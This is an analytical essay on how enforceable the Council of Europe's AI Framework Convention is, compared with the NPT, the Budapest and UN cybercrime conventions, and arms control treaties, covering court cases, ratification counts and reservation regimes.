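In Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, each Party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline and does not define good faith. It was part of a bargain in which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and five kept them for the time being.

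In 1996 the International Court of Justice interpreted Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty very strictly. The General Assembly had asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was lawful. The judges were divided on that question, but they agreed unanimously that states must pursue disarmament talks in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. They wrote that the duty went beyond conduct and required "a precise result". This gave the vague words a definite meaning, but the nuclear powers carried on much as before. In 2021, for example, Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads, after planning to reduce it to 180. Critics called this a breach of Article VI, but no court has ruled on it.

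The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, tried to get such a ruling. In 2014 it filed cases against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, and none of the other six agreed to appear. In October 2016 the Court dismissed the remaining three cases without considering whether those states had negotiated in good faith. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed, because the country's earlier public statements had not made clear to each state that it was being accused. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

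The cases formally failed on jurisdiction, but the vagueness of Article VI made them harder to win. The Marshall Islands' statement had criticised the nuclear states in general terms, and a duty without dates or numbers makes it difficult to accuse a particular state of a specific failure. If Article VI had required a treaty by 1990, a letter pointing out the missed deadline would have created a dispute.

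In February 2017 Britain changed its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction to exclude disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four recognised nuclear powers also consented. The Marshall Islands had also sued the United States in an American court, and lost on appeal in 2017. The judges held that Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was not directly enforceable in federal courts and that an order to negotiate would intrude on decisions that belong to the president and Congress.

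### What the courts needed

The Dutch and American judges both faced a vague treaty duty. The Dutch constitution told judges to apply treaties that protect individuals, and Dutch law let a foundation sue in the public interest. The American judges had no equivalent of either rule for Article VI. Access to a court without the accused government's consent seems to matter more than the wording of the duty. The AI Convention provides no such court for disputes between states.

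Judges also looked for a measure from outside the treaty. Climate science supplied a range of percentage cuts in emissions, and years of conference decisions showed that governments accepted it. The Dutch state's own earlier target made the range harder to dismiss. Courts have no comparable measure of how fast disarmament talks should go. AI lies somewhere between the two. No single quantity measures the risk from AI as tonnes of carbon dioxide measure emissions, but judges could consult technical standards, the AI Act, or HUDERIA, a method for assessing AI's impact on rights that the Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted in November 2024. HUDERIA is not binding, but judges used the 25 per cent figure even though it was not binding either.

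It also helped that the Netherlands could comply alone. A court can order one government to close a power station, but disarmament talks require other states to take part. A government can meet most of its duties under the AI Convention alone, since it can make its own agencies assess and record risks whatever other countries do.

The first cases are likely to resemble a Dutch one about SyRI, a system that combined government data on residents to flag possible welfare fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI for violating the right to private life. The government had not disclosed how the model worked or which indicators it used, so neither the court nor the people affected could check it. The judges did not need to decide how accurate a fraud model must be. Similar reasoning would suit Article 16, because a judge can more easily tell whether a record exists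 than whether a risk was acceptable.

The European Union is the only Party so far. Treaties it concludes bind its institutions and member states, and its Court of Justice interprets them. People can rely directly on a treaty provision only if it is clear and does not depend on further legislation, and "adopt or maintain measures" would probably fail that test. In 2011, in a case about protecting brown bears in Slovakia, the Court found that a similar clause in an environmental treaty depended too much on national rules for an association to enforce it directly. But the Court told national judges to interpret their own procedural law, as far as possible, in line with the treaty's aims, so that the association could go to court.

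Once the AI Convention is in force, a lawyer in Madrid could use Article 16 in the same way, to argue for a generous reading of the rules on keeping records about a risky system. Article 12 would help much less, because a duty to promote reliability "as appropriate" gives a judge little reason to prefer one reading to another.

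## Reporting, disputes and entry into force

The AI Convention is not yet in force, so its duties do not bind any government. Under Article 30, it takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which begins once five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories, one ratification (the EU's) and no date of entry into force. No other ratification seems to have followed by early December. Some websites say the treaty took effect in 2025. That cannot be right, because the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) names the EU as the first Party, and the EU joined only in May 2026.

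### Four ratifications short

The EU counts towards the five ratifications the treaty requires, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because it is not itself a member. The treaty therefore needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from members. All 27 EU countries are members, but the Council of the European Union decided in April 2026 that "only the Union should become a party", so they cannot supply any.

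Of the 19 members outside the EU, 15 have signed, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not. The fourth ratification could come from one of these 19 states or from a signatory outside Europe, such as Japan.

Under Article 30, entry into force depends on the number of ratifications, regardless of country size. Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino, with fewer than 600,000 inhabitants between them, could bring the treaty into force by themselves. Even if all four ratified in December 2026, it would not take effect before 1 April 2027. Switzerland is at least discussing ratification, and a conference in Zurich considered its path to ratifying in September 2026.

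### What starts when the treaty does

When the treaty enters into force, it sets up a Conference of the Parties, and its parties must report, oversee AI domestically and settle disputes peacefully. The European Court of Human Rights and HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's voluntary assessment method, are outside the treaty but also affect how states apply it. The table covers the same five questions for each.

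| Mechanism | Whom does it bind? | To what conduct? | Can outsiders detect a breach? | Who decides? | What follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference (Article 23) | All Parties | Consult "periodically"; adopt rules within 12 months | Yes, if the rules are late | The Parties | Nothing specified |
| Reports (Article 24) | Each Party | Report within two years, then "periodically" | Yes, if a report is late; hardly, if it is incomplete | The Parties | Nothing specified |
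| National oversight (Article 26) | Each Party | Give an independent body adequate powers and resources | Easily, if no body exists; otherwise with effort | The Parties | Nothing specified |
| Disputes (Article 29) | Parties in dispute | Seek a peaceful settlement | Only the other side is likely to know | Nobody, unless both sides agree | Whatever they agree |
| HUDERIA | Nobody | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Nothing |
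| European Court of Human Rights | All 46 Council of Europe members | Respect the European Convention on Human Rights | Yes, if a victim finds out and sues | Judges | A binding judgment, often with compensation |

The treaty's one sanction is that the Conference may restrict the participation of a Party that the Council of Europe has expelled for a serious violation of its founding principles, as it expelled Russia in 2022. A similar rule covers Parties from outside the organisation. But the sanction applies to a state's conduct in general, so a Party that ignored every article on AI while remaining in good standing could still participate fully.

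### The Conference and the EU's 27 votes

The Conference can identify problems, propose amendments, hold public hearings and recommend how to interpret the treaty. Under Article 23, the Secretary General convenes it "whenever necessary", and must do so if a majority of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers requests it. Under the narrower reading in the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, the Conference can meet only on such a request. If that reading prevailed, a Party with a complaint in a Conference of five Parties would have to persuade two others, or the Committee of Ministers, to request a meeting.

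The Conference's recommendations are not binding, although under the Explanatory Report Parties are expected to take them into account in good faith. They would carry more weight if every Party agreed to them, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to consider later agreements between the parties on a treaty's meaning. In its 2014 judgment on Japanese whaling in the Antarctic, the International Court of Justice accepted that the whaling commission's recommendations could affect interpretation if states had adopted them by consensus or unanimously. It refused to treat resolutions that Japan had not supported as an agreement on the treaty's meaning. A recommendation on what counts as "other appropriate measures" for companies would therefore carry most weight if it were unanimous, but seeking unanimity would give the Party with the loosest practice a say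 in how strict the recommendation was.

Amending the treaty is harder still, because the Committee of Ministers has to approve an amendment and then every Party has to accept it. The drafters meant this procedure for small technical changes and expected states to make large ones by protocol.

The treaty leaves the number of votes each Party has to the Conference's rules of procedure, which the Conference must adopt by consensus within twelve months of entry into force. EU governments want 27 votes, one for each member state. A single vote would give the EU the same weight as San Marino. With 27 votes, the EU would hold 27 out of 31 in a Conference of itself and four others. If every current signatory ratified, it would still hold a majority, with 27 out of 47.

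Other Parties would have good arguments against the 27 votes. The Explanatory Report promises "equal participation of all Parties in the decision-making process". The usual formula, found for example in the UN climate convention, gives an organisation like the EU as many votes as it has member states that are Parties, and here no member state is a Party. The EU could answer that 27 governments gave up their own seats so that it could join alone. Consensus requires that no Party maintains an objection, so any Party can block the 27 votes, and the EU can block any rules that leave them out. A deadlock would also delay the national reports, because the Conference sets their format under the same rules.

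The Council of the European Union has prepared a fallback in which the Commission should propose that member states join the treaty alongside the EU if the EU cannot get 27 votes. This would add Parties and therefore votes, but it is unlikely to help bring the treaty into force, since the Conference will write its rules only after the treaty takes effect. The new Parties would also change less than one might expect from their number, because Article 27 requires EU members to apply EU rules in their dealings with each other. France and Germany, for example, would owe the treaty's duties mainly to Parties outside the EU.

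The same article covers other Parties to the extent that EU rules bind them. This could include Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which take part in the EU's internal market. If these countries are among the first to ratify, the Conference may start with few members that have a reason to hold the EU to the treaty itself rather than to the AI Act.

### Reports and national oversight

The two-year deadline for the first report is one of the most precise duties in the treaty, but the requirements for its content are much looser. A Party must give only "details of the activities undertaken", so a government could list its laws and training courses without discussing whether they work. The treaty doesn't require Parties to publish their reports, and it appoints nobody to check them. By contrast, the 1995 treaty on national minorities has an advisory committee that examines governments' reports.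 The AI Conference can only propose to the Committee of Ministers ways of bringing in experts.

Hoxtell expects the first ratifiers to set the precedent for how much Parties disclose, and warns that a high standard might discourage others from ratifying. Hoxtell expected EU members to form the largest group of early ratifiers, but since the Council's decision, the EU will instead file one report for 27 countries.

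Much of that report is predictable, because the EU relies on the AI Act and other EU law to carry out the treaty. The European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026), which two committees backed by 77 votes to 19, describes the treaty as an "international baseline" that EU law already exceeds. The EU could therefore truthfully report full compliance without naming any rule it adopted because of the treaty.

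National oversight looks stronger in the treaty's text. Article 26 requires each Party to "establish or designate" one or more bodies to oversee compliance. It also uses the treaty's firmest verb, "shall ensure", to require that these bodies act independently and have the necessary powers, expertise and resources. A national regulator can demand an agency's files, which the Conference cannot do, and can also impose fines if national law allows it. If a government named no such body, or left one without staff, another Party could fairly call that a breach.

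But the Explanatory Report accepts oversight units inside the government bodies that supervise AI, as long as they are separate enough from the people they oversee. These units and other oversight bodies oversee the treaty's duties only "as given effect by the Parties". If a government has implemented a duty through a non-binding circular, its regulator can only check compliance with that circular. Hoxtell adds that small states may lack the money for effective oversight and that larger ones may choose to do the minimum.

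### Disputes between Parties

Article 29 gives no court automatic jurisdiction over disputes between Parties. The Parties can take a dispute to the Conference only if they all agree to, and the Conference can only advise them.

Some states, including Norway, Switzerland and Japan, have accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in advance, so one of them could still try to sue another there over the AI Convention. The respondent would probably argue that Article 29 leaves it to both sides to choose how to settle the dispute. The EU, currently the treaty's only Party, could not be sued there because only states can appear before the court.

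### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe developed HUDERIA with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, to turn the treaty's general language on risk into steps an official can follow. An organisation first examines a system's context to identify risks and decide whether to assess it further. It then consults the people the system may affect, rates the possible harms, including how serious, widespread and reversible they are, and plans how to reduce them. The method brings back reversibility, which negotiators had dropped from the treaty's article on risk.

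HUDERIA is voluntary, and any government or company may use it, including those in countries that have not signed the treaty. The Council of Europe has tested it with members and observers, and in June 2025 it trained about 100 people from 30 countries, including some from small companies. Hoxtell thinks HUDERIA could make national assessments more alike, but notes that its flexibility could also lead states to apply the treaty inconsistently and that funding for further training was uncertain.

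The EU needs HUDERIA less than a country with no AI law does, because the AI Act already requires some public bodies and providers of public services to assess the effect of high-risk systems on fundamental rights. HUDERIA could still matter in a dispute, because a government that skipped a step in a free, published method would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

### The indirect route through Strasbourg

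The European Court of Human Rights rules only on the European Convention on Human Rights, so it cannot find that a state has broken the AI Convention. A person who thinks that a welfare algorithm violated their privacy must first go through the national courts, then apply to the Court within four months and argue from the right to private life. The judges can use the AI Convention when they decide what that right requires. For example, they could treat Article 16 as evidence that European governments regard documented risk assessment as a normal safeguard.

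The European Court of Human Rights could draw on the AI Convention even in a case against a state that hasn't ratified it. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), the Court ruled for a union of municipal workers and relied partly on articles of the European Social Charter that Turkey had not accepted. It could use the AI Convention in the same way in a judgment against France, which has left ratification to the EU, or Serbia, which hasn't signed.

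Unlike the treaty's own machinery, this route offers a binding decision and a body, the Committee of Ministers, that supervises whether the state complies. But it depends on a victim who knows that an AI system harmed them, and the case may take many years. A risk spread across the whole population is harder to bring to court, although the Swiss climate case shows that an association can sometimes do so. The Court also has no jurisdiction over the EU's own institutions, because the EU has not yet joined the European Convention on Human Rights.

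### Do treaties without sanctions work?

A 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* casts doubt on treaties built like this one. It brought together the quantitative studies of whether treaties achieve their aims. According to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies. Of these, 82 gave enough detail for their results to be combined statistically in a meta-analysis. They covered 53 treaties.

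*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, found that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall. Some of the latter seemed to do harm. Studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with worse human rights practices and more child labour.

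The team then compared four design features of treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results, while complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not. Co-author Mathieu Poirier defined enforcement in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* as a treaty's provision for a particular penalty or other consequence imposed by a court, committee or similar legal body. The AI Convention has oversight and reporting but no sanction for breaking its duties on AI, so it lacks the only one of the four features associated with better results.

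The team's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had listed "naming and shaming" as a form of enforcement alongside fines and legal penalties. Criticism in the Conference of the Parties might have counted as enforcement under that wording, but it doesn't meet Poirier's definition.

Studies found the largest effects when they measured from signature, much smaller effects from ratification, and none from entry into force. The team infers that treaties work mainly through the attention and contact between governments that surround negotiation and signing. If so, most of what the AI Convention can achieve may have happened in 2024, and the four missing ratifications matter less than they seem to. But governments often change their laws before they ratify, to comply from the first day. A study that measures from ratification would miss those changes,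 even if the prospect of a binding duty had caused them.

The evidence has other weaknesses. The 53 treaties are a tiny share of more than 250,000, and researchers chose them because data were available. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may have shown no benefit only because nobody had studied them rigorously enough. To combine outcomes as different as child labour and migration, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. The Z-statistic grows with sample size as well as effect size, so it is a poor guide to how much good a treaty did. Human rights scores can also worsen when monitors get better at finding abuses.

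The finding on enforcement is a correlation. Treaties with sanctions may do better partly because governments accept sanctions more readily when they already intend to comply. Trade treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms, perhaps because a country that raises a tariff can expect its trading partners to respond in kind. The AI Convention has no comparable protection, since a government gains little by weakening its own citizens' safeguards in response to another's breach. The case for a sanction is therefore stronger here than in trade. But the governments that would not accept binding rules for their companies in 2024 would be very unlikely to have signed a treaty that punished them for breaking such rules.

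## Reservations and optional protocols in the Budapest Convention on cybercrime

More than twenty years before the AI Convention, the Council of Europe handled disagreement between governments differently. Its *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), known as the Budapest Convention, sets precise duties and lists the ways a state may depart from them. Parties must criminalize defined acts, give their police defined powers and help one another's investigators. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) records 82 Parties as of June 2026, including every Council of Europe member except Ireland, which has signed but not ratified the convention.

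The negotiators had an easier start than those who drafted the AI Convention. A 1989 Council of Europe recommendation on computer crime had already brought national definitions closer together, according to the Council's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001). So when talks began in 1997, governments knew roughly where their criminal codes differed and could name the differences they wanted to keep. The United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa negotiated alongside the Council's member states.

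### Illegal access

Article 2 requires each Party to make it a crime to intentionally access "the whole or any part of a computer system without right". A Party may narrow the offence by requiring that the intruder broke through a security measure, that they meant to obtain data or had some other dishonest intent, or that the computer was connected to another one.

Suppose an office cleaner reads a manager's email on an unlocked computer. This is a crime under the broad form of the offence, but not in a country that requires a breach of security, because there was no password to get past. However, no permitted variation lets a country leave it legal to break a password on a networked computer to steal data. A government with no law against that would violate the Convention, and other Parties could establish this by reading its criminal code.

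Under Article 40, a state that adds an optional requirement to an offence must declare it when it signs or ratifies. The United States, for example, declared that its offence of illegal access requires intent to obtain data. These choices also affect other Parties, because a state may sometimes refuse to help unless the conduct is also a crime under its own law. Investigators in a country without the intent requirement might therefore get no help from a country that has it when someone accessed a computer without intending to obtain data.

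### The closed list of reservations

Declarations under Article 40 mostly add conditions to an offence, while reservations can remove part of a duty. Article 42 lists nine permitted reservations and ends, "No other reservation may be made."

| Subject | What a Party may reserve | What it must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging data (Article 4) | Punish only damage that causes serious harm | Punish the serious cases |
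| Hacking tools (6) | Leave most dealings in them unpunished | Punish the sale or distribution of passwords and access codes |
| Child sexual abuse material (9) | Leave out possession, procurement, and images that show no real minor | Punish making images of real minors for distribution online, and distributing them there |
| Copyright (10) | Waive criminal liability in limited circumstances | Provide other effective remedies |
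| Attempts (11) | Leave attempts unpunished | Punish aiding and abetting |
| Live collection of traffic data (14) | Limit it to listed offences, or exempt some closed networks | Allow it for at least the offences that justify intercepting content |
| Jurisdiction (22) | Leave out ships, aircraft and nationals abroad | Cover crimes on its own territory |
| Preserving data for another Party (29) | Refuse if the conduct is probably legal at home | Help with the treaty's own offences |
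| Federal states (41) | Fit national measures to the division of powers | Keep "broad and effective" law enforcement and co-operate with other Parties |

Each of the nine permitted reservations is limited, so a state that made all of them would still have substantial duties. A state can make reservations only when it signs or ratifies, so a later government cannot add one when a duty becomes inconvenient. Article 43 requires Parties to withdraw reservations "as soon as circumstances so permit", and the Secretary General may ask about their plans. This duty has no deadline and is probably unenforceable, but reservations are on the public record.

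The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Council of Europe Convention on Cybercrime* (2005) recommended that the United States ratify with six reservations and five declarations. The treaty has bound the country since January 2007. One reservation limits the duty to criminalize sexual images of minors that involve no real child to what the US Constitution allows. The Supreme Court had struck down a federal ban on such images in 2002, so the United States could hardly have accepted the duty in full.

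The reservation to Article 9 shows how an opt-out can become more important over time. The article covers "realistic images representing a minor", which fits AI-generated images although the drafters wrote it long before today's image generators existed. But a Party that fully excluded that category has no duty under the treaty to criminalize such images.

### Company liability

Article 12 requires every Party to make a company liable when someone in a leading position commits one of the treaty's offences for the company's benefit, or when poor supervision by such a person makes it possible for an employee to do so. For example, a company is liable if its sales director hacks a rival's customer list for it, or if a junior salesperson does so because no manager was checking.

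Article 12 lets states choose between criminal, civil and administrative liability for legal persons, but Article 13 requires sanctions that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", including monetary penalties. Article 42 allows no reservation to either article. These rules are much firmer than Article 3 of the AI Convention, which lets each Party choose how to address private actors.

The comparison has limits. American law had held companies liable for their employees' crimes for about a century, so Article 12 required little change in US law. The article also covers crimes committed for a company's benefit, not the safety of its products. An AI developer whose chatbot helped a stranger write malicious code would normally fall outside it, because no one at the company had committed an offence for its benefit.

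### Refusing to help, and protecting suspects

The Budapest Convention also has a security exemption. When two Parties have no other assistance treaty or arrangement, Article 27 lets either refuse a request if it considers the offence political, or considers that helping would probably harm its "sovereignty, security, ordre public or other essential interests". (*Ordre public* means a state's fundamental public policy.) The words "it considers" make this a self-judging clause, meaning that the refusing state decides for itself whether the exemption applies.

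But a state that refuses a request must consider helping in part or under conditions, and must give its reasons. The exemption also applies to one request at a time, so a Party that refuses to hand over an intelligence officer's emails must still help with the next fraud case. Article 3(2) of the AI Convention, by contrast, can exempt a whole surveillance programme.

The Budapest Convention defines police powers more precisely than the limits on them. For example, police must be able to order a company to preserve data for up to 90 days, and each Party must run a contact point around the clock. Article 15 requires safeguards in national law that give "adequate protection of human rights and liberties" and respect proportionality, but it requires independent supervision, such as a judge's approval, only "as appropriate in view of the nature of the procedure or power".

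ARTICLE 19's *The Council of Europe Convention on Cybercrime* (2022), a briefing by a free-expression organisation, concludes that the treaty and its protocols do not strike a proper balance, but credits the treaty with requiring intent for its offences and avoiding many faults of national cybercrime laws, such as crimes based on the content of speech. Article 15 of the treaty ties its safeguards to the human rights treaties each Party has accepted, so protection is uneven. The European Court of Human Rights can review a police search in Portugal but not one in Tunisia, although both countries are Parties.

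The Council of Europe tries to reduce this unevenness when new countries apply. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo (2025) explain in *From Budapest to Hanoi* that the Council examines an applicant's laws, including its safeguards, before inviting it to join. Every existing Party must also consent. This gives governments a reason to improve their laws before they join, but it can't stop a later government from weakening them.

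### Racist speech and the first protocol

Many of the governments negotiating in the late 1990s wanted the treaty to make online racist propaganda a crime. Others objected on grounds of free expression, and the American constitution protects most such speech. The negotiators moved the offence to a separate protocol rather than weaken it until everyone could accept it. The protocol opened for signature in January 2003.

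The protocol covers racist material, threats and insults, and the denial of genocide. A Party may decide not to punish genocide denial at all, but it may not make a reservation on threats. By June 2026, 38 states had joined the protocol and nine more had signed it. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan had done neither.

Using a separate protocol kept the United States as a Party to the main treaty and preserved a fairly definite duty for the states that wanted one, but it left a gap in co-operation. If a German prosecutor asks for the identity of someone who posted racist insults on an American platform, the United States has no treaty duty to treat the posts as a crime, and can probably refuse the request if the posts are legal there.

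The AI Convention's negotiators could have put the rules on private companies in a protocol in the same way. That would have made the main text clearer, but a state that did not join the protocol would have had no obligations on private AI. Under the clause they chose, every Party must at least "address" the risks.

### The second protocol

Police who want to identify the user of a foreign email account normally ask the other country's government, which obtains the information from the company. The second protocol lets them ask the company directly for basic subscriber details. It also provides for faster co-operation in emergencies and for joint investigation teams.

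Drafting of the protocol ran from September 2017 to 2021 and included nine plenaries, 16 drafting group sessions and more than 50 online subgroup meetings. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo report that the EU and the United States negotiated the article on personal data at great length. The protocol opened for signature in May 2022.

The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* is still not in force. In November 2026 it had 52 signatories but only four of the five ratifications it needs, from Serbia, Japan, Hungary and Costa Rica. The United States has signed but not ratified it. Like the main treaty, the protocol permits certain listed reservations, and a Party may even reserve the right not to apply the article on direct requests to companies.

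More than nine years after negotiations began, the second cybercrime protocol still binds no state, even though its parent treaty was well established and police forces wanted it. This is a bad sign for the AI Convention, whose defenders expect protocols to add the detail that the main text lacks.

### What the treaty committee does

The Budapest Convention provides little enforcement through international institutions. Its dispute clause is much like Article 29 of the AI Convention. Article 46 provides only that the Parties "shall, as appropriate, consult periodically".

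The Parties used that brief clause to set up a standing body, the Cybercrime Convention Committee. According to Europe Watchdog's *Fight against Cybercrime*, it holds two plenaries a year, and each Party has one vote. It picks a few articles at a time and assesses how Parties apply them.

- Its first assessment dealt with preserving data. It found that some Parties had no specific preservation order and relied on general powers such as search and seizure, which the committee did not regard as a full substitute.
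- Its 2014 assessment of mutual assistance found that requests normally took between six and 24 months to answer, and that investigators abandoned many of them.

The committee cannot punish anyone for such delays, but it set up a working group on evidence held in the cloud, whose 2017 recommendation led to the second protocol. The assessments depended on the treaty's precise wording, which let reviewers ask a government which law allows a preservation order and how long it takes to answer a request. It would be harder to assess whether a Party to the AI Convention has taken, "as appropriate", measures to promote reliable AI.

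The committee also writes guidance notes, which set out the Parties' shared understanding of the treaty without amending it. One note covers botnets, networks of hijacked computers that the treaty does not mention, and explains which of the 2001 offences apply to them. The notes are not binding, but they have let Parties apply the treaty to new kinds of attack. The AI Convention's Conference of the Parties could issue similar notes, and its mandate to make recommendations on interpretation is more explicit than anything in Article 46 of the Budapest Convention.

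### The UN convention signed in Hanoi

Some governments never accepted the Budapest Convention because they had not helped to write it. South Africa took part in the talks and signed the convention but did not ratify it, citing sovereignty. China, India and Russia did not join. Russia sent UN members a draft global treaty in 2017, and in 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to open negotiations, with the United States and European countries opposed.

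The resulting United Nations Convention against Cybercrime borrows heavily from the treaty it was meant to rival. The Council of Europe's *Conventions on cybercrime* (2024) found that eight of its offences and most of its police powers were "more or less identical" to those in the Budapest text. The UN treaty adds crimes such as grooming children and sharing intimate images without consent, and leaves out copyright offences. Some of the borrowed offences are also broader. For example, fraud in the Budapest Convention requires a loss of property, whereas the UN version can also cover a deception that makes someone "do or omit to do anything" they otherwise would not.

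The Budapest Convention and the UN convention differ most in the reservations they allow. The UN convention has no closed list of reservations, so states have wide freedom under the Vienna Convention's general rule. Verdragenbank's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, records how the first three states to ratify used that freedom.

Qatar rejected the three articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, saying they were contrary to Islamic law and national values. The Budapest Convention would have let it opt out of parts of the first article, such as the duty to criminalize possession, but not the duty to punish distribution. Azerbaijan's reservations are narrower, and two of them closely follow variations that the Budapest text permits. Vietnam declared that the treaty has no direct effect in its courts.

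The UN convention is formally stronger on disputes because it lets states take them to the International Court of Justice. But a Party may opt out, and Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam all did.

The UN cybercrime convention's safeguards are mixed. Critics such as Microsoft complained that it drops the Budapest Convention's requirement of "adequate protection" and names no human rights treaty, referring only to each state's existing obligations. China therefore has weaker obligations under it, because it has not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. However, the UN text forbids any reading that would permit the suppression of free expression, which is new in a UN crime treaty. A state may also refuse assistance if it has substantial grounds to believe a request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions. Iran forced seven votes on removing safeguards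 and lost them all. Unlike the Budapest Convention, the treaty is open to any UN member without a review of that state's laws.

Negotiators of the UN Cybercrime Convention also used a protocol to get past a deadlock. Russia had proposed vaguely defined crimes of "extremism" and "subversive activity". The chair kept them out of the treaty, and in return governments agreed to hold talks on a protocol. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that China has since proposed an offence of deliberately spreading false information with AI, and that Russia wants to cover criminal uses of AI. The EU, Norway and the United Kingdom have urged restraint. Anjum and Abdalla argue that the main treaty already covers crimes committed with AI, since its offences do not depend on the technology used. The Budapest Convention's first protocol,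 on racism, settled a dispute by letting states that wanted a duty accept it without binding the others, whereas the UN protocol prolongs a dispute that most governments thought they had won.

By 4 December 2026, the UN Cybercrime Convention had 96 signatories but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect, according to Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026). The United States has not signed. Russia, which first proposed the treaty, plans to ratify it with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’* (2026).

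### Where the AI Convention puts its flexibility

The Budapest Convention allows nine reservations, while the AI Convention allows one, for federal states. That does not necessarily make the AI Convention stricter, because its scope and wording already let governments do less, so they seldom need a reservation.

| What a government wants | Budapest Convention | AI Convention |
|---|---|---|
| To spare private companies | Not possible for the treaty's offences | Declare that it will take "other appropriate measures" |
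| To protect a security secret | Refuse the particular request and give reasons | Treat the activity as outside the treaty, without notice |
| To keep a narrower national rule | Use a listed reservation or declaration | Adopt narrower measures and call them appropriate |
| To reduce its duties after joining | Leave the treaty | Change its declaration on companies, or loosen its measures |

Most of the ways out of an obligation in the Budapest column are recorded in writing, so other Parties can read them and object. In the AI column, this is true only of the declaration on companies. The number of reservations to a treaty is therefore a poor measure of how much it binds its Parties.

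The AI negotiators had reasons not to copy the Budapest design. Police benefit from cybercrime rules because other countries' help depends on shared definitions, and a government that breaks its commitments may get less help. A state that regulates its own welfare software gets no comparable benefit from other Parties. Precise lists also become outdated, and the Budapest Convention cannot be amended until every Party accepts the change.

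Timing was probably the bigger obstacle. The AI Convention could have required a written risk assessment for every AI system used in welfare, policing or hiring, with a listed reservation for, say, very small public bodies. But governments without their own AI laws would have had to guess which reservations they would need.

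## Inspection and escape clauses in arms control treaties

Governments can check compliance with many duties in the Budapest Convention on cybercrime by reading each other's criminal codes. A promise not to build weapons is harder to check, because a state can ban them by law and still build them in secret. Negotiators of arms control treaties therefore have to decide who may inspect, and on what terms a state may withdraw.

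| Treaty | What it bans or limits | How others check | Notice to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | Nuclear weapons, for all Parties except five | International inspectors track civilian nuclear material | Three months |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Biological agents with no peaceful justification | No inspectors; complaints go to the UN Security Council | Three months |
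| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Data exchange and on-site inspection until 2001 | Six months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Toxic chemicals intended for weapons | Declarations, routine inspections and challenge inspections | 90 days |
| New START, 2010 | Long-range nuclear forces above fixed numbers | Data exchange and up to 18 inspections a year | Three months |

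The treaties' exit clauses are nearly identical. A Party may withdraw if "it decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The clauses are self-judging, so although the withdrawing state must explain its decision, nobody can overrule it. The treaties differ much more in what other governments know about that state when it withdraws.

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

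Article I of the *Biological Weapons Convention* (1972) forbids Parties to make or keep biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but it may not stockpile anthrax by the tonne. Because the ban depends on purpose, it covers organisms that nobody could have listed in 1972. When the Parties met in Geneva in August 2026, the chair pointed to recent reports of AI systems designing viruses unknown in nature, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The treaty already forbids Parties to make such a virus as a weapon.

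The Biological Weapons Convention restricts work based on its purpose, which is hard to verify. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same fermenters, and the treaty has no inspectors to check how they are used. A Party that suspects another can consult it or complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The only complaint so far came from Russia in 2022, against the United States and Ukraine. China alone voted with Russia, and the Council declined to investigate.

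Britain's original draft of the Biological Weapons Convention included on-site verification and a ban on research. The United States and the Soviet Union deleted both when they negotiated the final text, as Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a submission to the US Congress. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities, some of them in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

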